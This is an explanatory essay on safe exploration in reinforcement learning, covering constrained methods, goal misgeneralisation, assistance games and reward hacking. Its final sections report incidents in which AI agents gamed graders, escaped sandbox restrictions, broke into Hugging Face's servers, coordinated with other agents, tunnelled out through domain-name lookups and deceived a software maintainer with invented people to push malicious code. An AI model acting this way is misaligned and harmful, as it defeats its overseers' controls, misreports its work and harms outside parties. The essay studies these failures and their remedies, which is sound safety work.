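where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the budget. The agent can't buy extra cost with extra reward, as it could if the designer simply subtracted a fixed penalty.

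The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't forbid disasters. If a crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy that crashes in 1 per cent of episodes is acceptable. If the agent can't continue after a crash, the limit has to be close to zero, and the agent can't learn what causes crashes by crashing.

Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, applies the constraint to each update of a neural network policy:

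$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\quad \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

A_r is how much more reward an action brings than the current policy earns on average from the same state, and A_c is the same for cost. The expectations use states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would choose, so the left side of the cost constraint is only an estimate of the new policy's cost. The estimate is accurate only when the policy changes little, so the last condition limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

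In theory, each policy that constrained policy optimization (CPO) produces during training nearly satisfies the constraint. But the program estimates the costs from limited data and solves the optimization problem only approximately. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) class CPO among methods that ensure safety only after they converge and may break the constraint while learning.

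In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a benchmark for safe exploration. The announcement describes the aim of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards, and contact with a hazard adds to the cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration.

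*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes measuring safety during learning by the average cost over the whole of training. Suppose two cars both end up driving perfectly, one after 10 crashes and the other after 10,000. Their average costs would differ, even though a test of their final policies couldn't distinguish them.

CPO failed to keep to the budget in nearly all the environments. A simpler Lagrangian method did better. It maximises reward minus λ times cost and raises λ while the cost is over budget, much as EIPO adjusts the weight on the task's reward. Agents without a constraint earned more reward but ran into far more hazards. All these agents started with no information about which objects were dangerous, so even the successful ones learned partly by hitting them. A later suite, *Safety Gymnasium*, added tasks with several agents, camera input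 and a library of 16 algorithms.

### Expanding from a safe start

An agent can explore without accidents if it starts somewhere safe and knows how quickly danger can increase. Suppose a rover tips over on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and its designer knows that the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. If the slope is 10 degrees where the rover stands, all the ground within 10 metres is safe. If it then drives 10 metres and measures a slope of 16 degrees, it can add all the ground within 7 metres of the new spot to the area it knows is safe.

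The rover can learn where it would tip over without ever tipping over. But if the slope can really change by 4 degrees per metre, the ground 10 metres away could be at 50 degrees, and the rover could tip over on its first trip. It will also never reach a gentle plateau beyond a band of steep ground, however valuable the plateau is.

A state can look safe when it is already too late to avoid danger. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it can no longer stop in time, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during learning to remain safe indefinitely, so a policy doesn't count as safe just because the agent stops collecting data before an accident.

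Methods that use no outside help rely on strong assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lists the assumptions behind two earlier results: the agent knows a policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin, it periodically returns to the start, and it observes the safety costs.

Plaut makes different assumptions, under which an agent can either follow its trained policy or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no new information, while acting in an unfamiliar state could cause an arbitrarily large loss. The agent acts only within a limited distance of familiar states, and this distance is larger when it has more time to benefit from what it learns. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps, T, if rewards change gradually with distance and each state is drawn independently from the same distribution. Independence often fails in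 real tasks because an agent's earlier actions affect the state it faces next.

Language models can abstain too. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 models acted as agents on 144 simulated tasks with tools. A prompt told them to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or lacked the knowledge to judge them. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Another language model gave the scores, and the experiment didn't include a prompt that mentioned safety without offering the option to quit.

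### Practising away from the danger

An agent learning to drive can crash in a simulator without real-world consequences, then start again. The designer has to know how far the simulator may differ from reality, because the agent can learn to rely on a road surface or braking distance that exists only in the simulator.

People can also judge behaviour that never took place. Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a program should learn a model of the environment from existing data, use it to generate imagined behaviour, including unsafe behaviour, and ask a person to rate the results. The agent can then learn that driving into a lake is bad without doing it. The model must be able to depict the lake realistically, and the person must be able to see what is wrong. The method is of little use against dangers that are missing from the data and that nobody thinks to imagine.

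Cohen and colleagues compare such preparation with childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she might break an arm but not her neck, until she can judge for herself which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

### Keeping every episode within the limit

Several studies from 2026 combine a cost budget, a safe starting policy and cautious expansion. SOOPER, the method of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begins with a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. The agent takes the action its exploring policy suggests only if

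$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far, and Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the conservative policy. If the inequality fails, the agent switches to the conservative policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. An action that could add another 5 is allowed, but one that could add 7 is not.

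The agent practises without risk in its own model of the environment. Each simulated episode ends where the conservative policy would take over, and the agent receives the return that policy is estimated to earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the takeover only when it can earn more by doing so. A bonus for uncertainty also draws it towards places where more data could show that further policies are safe. Without this bonus, the agent might never be able to certify the best policy as safe.

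Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the expected-cost budget in every episode and that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the initial policy is safe and that the designer knows limits on how irregular the environment can be. The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between neural networks, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

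That version nevertheless stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks where the training and test dynamics differed, including tasks from Safety Gym. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it earned about twice the conservative policy's reward over five repetitions and met the cost constraint throughout.

Vignola and colleagues replace the pessimistic estimate with a set of sampled models. A policy must satisfy the constraint in every one of them, so that it is also safe in the real environment if at least one sample is close enough to it. If each sample has a chance q of being close, the number needed for a failure probability of δ is

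$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For δ = 0.05, this means 299 samples if q is 1 per cent and about three million if q is one in a million. The researchers acknowledge that their proof can require many samples, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their agent has no exploration bonus. It must collect a minimum amount of information in each episode, and it can maximise reward freely whenever the resulting behaviour is informative enough. They also tested it on real hardware. They state that safety without any prior knowledge is generally an ill-posed goal, because the agent can't certify any policy as safe.

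Other guarantees differ in what they allow at the start. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each policy in an initial estimation phase may exceed the limit by a bounded amount, and every policy after that is safe with high probability. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an algorithm learns by trying slightly altered versions of its policy, all of which keep a positive safety margin with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T iterations. For 99 per cent confidence over 10,000 iterations, δ has to be one in a million.

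SOOPER's race car also returned to a starting position after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn safely in one continuous run without resets, and how to guarantee that the agent avoids particular states, not just that it keeps its average cost low.

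## Whether the training algorithm or the learned policy chooses what to explore

An engineer who uses ε-greedy exploration can estimate the danger in advance. Suppose a household robot is safe whenever it follows its policy, and one random movement in 10,000 breaks something. With ε = 0.01, the robot makes about 10,000 random movements in a million steps, so it breaks about one thing. If that is too many, the engineer can lower ε. The policy does not affect when the random movements happen or what they are.

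The engineer can't make this calculation for a policy that has learned to gather information. The same network does the chores and chooses which cupboards to look in first, and it looks for whatever helps with the goal it learned in training. If the engineer intended a different goal, better exploration makes the robot better at pursuing the unintended one. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made this argument around the start of 2020, shortly after OpenAI released Safety Gym.

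### Exploring for the wrong goal

Hubinger's example is an agent that trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. The designer wants it to reach the end of the maze, but in training it gets the same reward for heading to the arrow. The designer then puts it in a larger maze, where the arrow is somewhere else. The agent may get lost, reach the end as intended, or navigate skilfully to the arrow instead. Hubinger worried most about the last outcome, because the agent would be competently pursuing something nobody wanted.

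Suppose the agent has learned to seek the arrow. In the larger maze it has good reason to look down side passages, since one of them may lead to the arrow. Hubinger calls this capability exploration, which means gathering information that helps the agent achieve the goal it already has. Objective exploration would mean finding out whether that goal is the intended one, for example by visiting both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which is right. If each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, a 20-step detour to the end reduces it by 0.2 and does nothing for the agent's current goal, so the agent has no reason to make the detour even though the designer would want it to.

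The agent could also find out that its goal is wrong and keep pursuing it. Hubinger therefore connected the problem to corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction by people. An agent that is only indifferent to changes in its goal does nothing to help people notice that the goal needs changing. He asked how to produce an agent that is indifferent in this way and also looks for information that would help people correct it.

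### Two objections

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, replied that Hubinger had mixed up across-episode and within-episode exploration. Hubinger had described entropy bonuses and random network distillation as learned exploration. Shah pointed out that with these methods, a human-designed algorithm directs exploration across training episodes, and the policy never evaluates what would be worth learning. Ordinary training also improves the return of a single episode, so it gives the policy no incentive to sacrifice reward now to benefit later training.

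Shah agreed that the policy directs the search within an episode, and he thought this happened all the time. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Its developers varied the game's conditions during training, and it learned to go and check how much health a monster called Roshan had in the current game.

Hubinger accepted the distinction and restated his concern that designers have to add an incentive for across-episode exploration, and that this incentive often conflicts with earning reward in the current episode. He saw research on safe exploration mainly as an attempt to reduce this conflict. But he also wanted researchers to ask whether each technique collects data that improves the agent's abilities or data that corrects its goal.

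Hubinger and Shah disagreed about whether a policy might explore across episodes for its own purposes. Hubinger thought that an agent aware of its training could have a reason to, because training could make it better at pursuing its current goal. Shah doubted that this would happen in episodic deep reinforcement learning, though he allowed that it might with an algorithm that planned across episodes. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's exploration choices can influence what it learns in training.

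Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, questioned the distinction. People learn without dividing their lives into episodes, and he expected episode boundaries to become weaker and probably obsolete in machine learning too. The two kinds of exploration would then merge. Hubinger agreed that he had perhaps overstated the distinction, but replied that the problem he had raised would remain, because an agent with a goal would still explore only as much as helped it achieve that goal. The merger would also weaken Shah's objection, because a robot that never stops learning chooses some of the data it will later learn from.

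### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment and use them for the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, the platform game from Plaut's tests, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was again always at the right-hand end during training, and the researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

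More exploration during training would not have prevented this. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward in every training level, so even a perfect explorer would have collected only data that fitted both goals. The agent needed some training levels in which the coin was not at the end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports similar results from a repeat of the experiment, and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level.

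An agent that ignores the coin still reaches it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program that switched at random among three ways of moving right got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and a trained agent did 3.6 percentage points better. A success rate of nearly 60 per cent is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is looking for the coin.

It may seem odd to say that a network trained to press buttons has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues' definition avoids looking inside the network. They compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the other that it is just carrying out a policy with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

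$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where the left side is the probability of the path under the first explanation and the right side is its probability under the second. A set of learned habits can meet this definition. Shah had made much the same point to Hubinger, who believed that the agent would need to carry out some kind of internal search.

Langosco and colleagues also adapted Hubinger's maze. Their agent was a mouse that always found cheese in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had given it no way to learn whether colour or shape mattered.

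These experiments support only part of Hubinger's argument. They show that training can leave the goal undetermined, and that the agent may then settle on the wrong one. But the agents were feedforward networks with no memory between steps, so they couldn't have investigated anything during an episode, and the results don't show a policy exploring to achieve a mistaken goal.

### Letting the training process look for the difference

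The training process can do some objective exploration itself, provided that its reward is right in the levels that matter. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in only one training level in 1,000. A policy that gets no reward in that level and the maximum reward in every other gets 99.9 per cent of the maximum average return, so training for the highest average return puts very little pressure on it to change. If the designer instead judges the policy by the level where its regret is greatest, it fails completely.

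*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on randomly varied levels with methods that choose levels by estimated regret, and concludes that the regret-based methods are a promising way to prevent goal misgeneralisation. These methods can find a rare level that exposes a misgeneralised goal, but only if the designer's level generator can produce such a level.

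People can also supply the missing information. Reddy and colleagues' program chooses imagined behaviour for a person to rate, in one method by selecting the behaviour whose reward its model predicts with the least certainty. The person then spends their time on the cases where the model is least reliable as a guide to what the designer intends.

### Writing uncertainty about the goal into the objective

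Shah also replied to Hubinger that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore that objective for the same reason it explores anything else: the information would help it earn more reward.

Researchers formalise this idea as an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and an agent share one reward function, but it depends on an intent θ that only the person knows. The agent starts with a prior over the possible intents and learns from what the person says and does. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, write the update as

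$$b_t(\theta)\;\propto\; b_{t-1}(\theta)\;\pi^{\text{user}}(a_t\mid s_{t-1},\theta)$$

Here b_t(θ) is the agent's probability for intent θ after turn t. The last factor is the probability that a person with that intent would take action a_t in situation s_{t−1}. The agent then maximises expected reward over the intents it considers possible, much as a Bayes-adaptive agent does over possible environments.

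Suppose the agent in Hubinger's maze believes there is a 70% chance that the designer wants it at the end and a 30% chance that the designer wants it at the arrow. The agent can go to only one of them, and the right place is worth 1 and the wrong place 0. Going straight to the end has an expected value of 0.7. If the agent can first ask the designer, the answer is always right, and asking subtracts c from the total, then asking is worth 1 − c. The agent should therefore ask if c is less than 0.3.

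The most it should pay depends on the circumstances:

| Probability of "end" | Circumstances | Value of acting at once | Highest cost worth paying to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Answer always right | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | Answer right 90 per cent of the time | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | Designer can correct a mistake afterwards, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | Answer always right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
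| 0.95 | Answer right 90 per cent of the time | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Answer always right, but the wrong place is worth −10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the fifth row, an answer of "arrow" would lower the probability of "end" from 0.95 to about 0.68, so the agent would go to the end anyway. The answer is informative, but no possible answer would change what the agent does. An agent that sought information gain for its own sake would still ask if the penalty for asking were small enough. The last row shows why a fairly confident agent should still check before an action that could be disastrous.

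Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a program called REVOIR that uses language models to make this comparison. It proposes several things the user might have meant and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected value of asking, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is higher than that of acting. In one set of tests, the program had to do cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences when its prompt included other users' preferences as examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

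In another test, the program answered ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, versions that tried to reduce uncertainty for its own sake were about as accurate as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. With a smaller model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total when users could correct its mistakes. These results support the principle, but language models simulated the users, and real people are harder to predict. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only together with a second.

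### Where the prior comes from

The calculation is only as good as the agent's prior over goals. Suppose the designer wants the agent to reach the end of the maze, but the agent gives this goal a probability of only 0.01. For a single maze, it won't ask if asking reduces its reward by even 0.02. It goes to the arrow and fails, although not asking was the right choice given its prior. If it expects 100 mazes with the same goal, one question could increase its expected reward by 1 unit, so it should ask at the start. But if it gives the end a probability of exactly zero, no number of mazes makes the question worthwhile, and no answer would change its mind. AIXI with a dogmatic prior behaves in much the same way, since it never tests the threat it believes in.

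The intended goal may also be missing from the agent's list. If the designer wants a map of the maze, an agent that asks "end or arrow?" will learn nothing useful from either answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that there are far too many possible intents to list, and that a trustworthy prior over them may not be available. They have a language model propose a handful and score how well each fits the conversation. This works only if one of the proposals is close to the real intent.

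Shah had assumed a well-specified distribution over objectives. Without one, he said, there is no proper way to explore the objective, just as there is no proper way to explore an environment without a prior over what one might find. Hubinger agreed that an agent should act optimally under the right uncertainty. But he didn't think it was clear what that distribution should be, how to train an agent to care about information about the objective, or how to verify success. Training is a serious difficulty because an agent trained in assistance games can also misgeneralise. It might learn to get approving replies from simulated users instead of doing what people want, just as an agent trained to collect coins can learn to run right instead.

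An agent also can't consider whether to pursue an object that it doesn't represent, and CoinRun agents may have this problem. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all, apparently because the coin had never mattered separately from the end of the level.

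## Loopholes and boundary violations found by exploring agents

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Other rewards have flaws that let some unintended behaviour score at least as well as the intended behaviour. Getting a high score this way is called reward hacking. The flaw does no harm until an agent happens to try the unintended behaviour, but from then on training reinforces that behaviour.

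### From one attempt in 10,000 to most of them

Suppose a language model trains with GRPO on tasks it can't solve properly, and one attempt in 10,000 uses a loophole that earns the full reward of 1. With 16 attempts in a group, the loophole first appears after 625 groups on average. Until then, every reward is 0, so the model learns nothing.

In the first group that contains it, the loophole attempt gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the other 15 gets −0.26. In the simple model from the algebra and geometry example, again with a step size of 0.1, this single update multiplies the odds of using the loophole by about 2.2. The next use then comes after about 290 groups instead of 625, and each further update shortens the wait again:

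| Updates that reinforced the loophole | Share of attempts that use it | Average wait for the next group that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 625 groups |
| 3 | 0.1% | 62 groups |
| 6 | 1% | 6.5 groups |
| 9 | 10% | 1.2 groups |

It takes 10,000 attempts on average to find the loophole, and fewer than 9,000 more before half of all attempts use it.

The loophole spreads more slowly if ordinary attempts also succeed. If eight attempts in a group succeed, one of them through the loophole, that attempt's advantage is only 1, and the odds of using the loophole rise by a factor of 1.2. If every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the loophole isn't reinforced. Training therefore reinforces loopholes most strongly on tasks that the model can't do as intended.

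More exploration makes both good solutions and loopholes easier to find. Suppose one run in 10,000 finds a better solution and one in 100,000 finds a loophole. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of finding the solution is 63 per cent and the chance of finding the loophole is about 10 per cent. If more varied behaviour makes each discovery ten times as likely, the chances rise to more than 99.99 per cent for the solution and 63 per cent for the loophole. The training algorithm receives only the rewards, so it can't reinforce one kind of discovery and not the other.

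### A boat that didn't finish the race

The best-known early case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

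According to OpenAI, the agent scored higher than any boat could by completing the course normally. More exploration would therefore not have led it back to the race. DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to reward shaping, because the points for targets weren't derived from a potential function and so changed which policy was best.

Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent learn from human demonstrations or from people's ratings of its behaviour. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. That is plausible in this case, because anyone watching the burning boat could see that something had gone wrong.

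### Cheating that increased during training

Ten years later, OpenAI looked for reward hacking in the training of its own language models, after some of them had broken into another company's systems. Its technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare outputs. It found a flaw in this arrangement, copied the original into its answer and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

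Another task required an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment widely, gave itself administrator rights and changed the timestamp directly. It too received a positive reward. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every one can be solved as intended.

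OpenAI used other models to review the written reasoning and actions from past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents probed out of bounds more often over time. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

This is what we would expect if training reinforced the loopholes, but it doesn't prove that it did. OpenAI chose the run because of what the model did later, and had no comparison run in which the cheating went unrewarded. It also used hindsight to improve its detection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later behaviour.

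### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions through a service for installing software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

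According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, carried out the investigation at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

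Impossible tasks played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to reconstruct the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They therefore looked for ways to fake a legitimate solution, and hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other test runs on Hugging Face.

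METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as set. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get around, so they could have passed with the flags they already had.

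METR's researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them. They warn that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view and may have described their reasoning too charitably.

### Deception in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

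In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but he refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, but these runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere.

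No agent escaped from AISI's test environment, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within its scope. But agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had everything they needed, so seemingly impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

### A question with a known answer

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives details from OpenAI's report. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post using only an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed which benchmark the task came from and looked for the answer in that benchmark's data. When that also failed, it began to test its network access.

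The agent found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. One of the first was about the capital of France. The answer showed that the route worked, though it didn't help with the blog post. The agent then sent 18 more questions, 14 with clues from the task and four about ways to reach more of the internet.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It had already paused some research after the July incident.

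### Whether this was exploration

The question about France is an example of deliberate exploration within an episode. The July agents did the same on a much larger scale, for example by setting up automatic signals to learn what happened after an agent submitted its answer. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do.

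But the agents had a use for what they learned. Most of their projects before the attack were aimed at getting a passing score. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems would give access to the software in its own test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, although METR notes that it may have run out of budget. An agent that valued novelty for its own sake would still have had plenty to explore. A curiosity reward isn't needed to explain the behaviour in these accounts, which fits what Hubinger called capability exploration, meaning exploration that serves a goal the agent already has.

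Some experiments are harder to explain as an agent's attempt to raise its own score. Several July agents volunteered for tests that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Shah had argued that ordinary training gives a policy no reason to make such a sacrifice. The sacrifice was often small, because other agents recruited volunteers that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. OpenAI also trains its models to work together on shared tasks, and it thinks this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone.

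The July agents weren't trying to find out what they were allowed to do, either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while a few refused to take part. AISI is less sure what its agents understood and can't say when they knew they were dealing with real people. It attributes its agents' behaviour to persistent pursuit of the task.

Faulty containment explains how far the July agents got, but not why they tried. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The company didn't run its usual monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

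### Remedies and their limits

Containment has to withstand every attempt, and large experiments involve many attempts. If each agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a gap, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of 20,000 agents will find it. In July, the first agent to find a way through could tell the others. OpenAI has since added more layers of isolation, but the September agent still found a gap. Closing a gap also doesn't change the agent's tendency to look for one.

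Telling agents clearly what they may do can help, and AISI acknowledges that it hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people. But the ExploitGym instructions did tell agents to use only the intended flaw, and hundreds of them broke this rule and tried to hide it. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about seven would still have remained, and a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords that others used.

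Engineers can also penalise agents for boundary violations. Suppose an honest attempt at an impossible task earns 0, an undetected violation earns 1 and a detected one earns −1. If monitors catch 80 per cent of violations, a violation earns −0.6 on average and training discourages it. If they catch only 40 per cent, it earns 0.2 on average and training reinforces it. Even when monitors catch most violations, training can still favour the kinds they miss. Deciding what to penalise is also hard, because an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what the designer wants.

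An agent that learns its limits from penalties has to break them first. OpenAI said that its reward "already correctly penalised this behaviour" in September, but the agent got through anyway. A penalty can make violations rarer in later runs but can't undo one that has already affected someone outside.

Checking the reward before training avoids this problem if the check finds the loophole. If one run in 10,000 finds a loophole, a trial of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They would also have to repeat the check during training, because a more capable policy will try things the tested one never did.

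OpenAI is also changing its rewards so that an agent can earn credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the GRPO example, the loophole would lose its advantage if honestly reporting that a task is impossible earned as much reward. But the grader has to identify which tasks are impossible, or agents will learn to give up on hard ones. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, yet OpenAI's models had failed to produce a correct answer on only 22 per cent of the tasks. Some of the tasks that looked solvable may therefore have been solved only by cheating.
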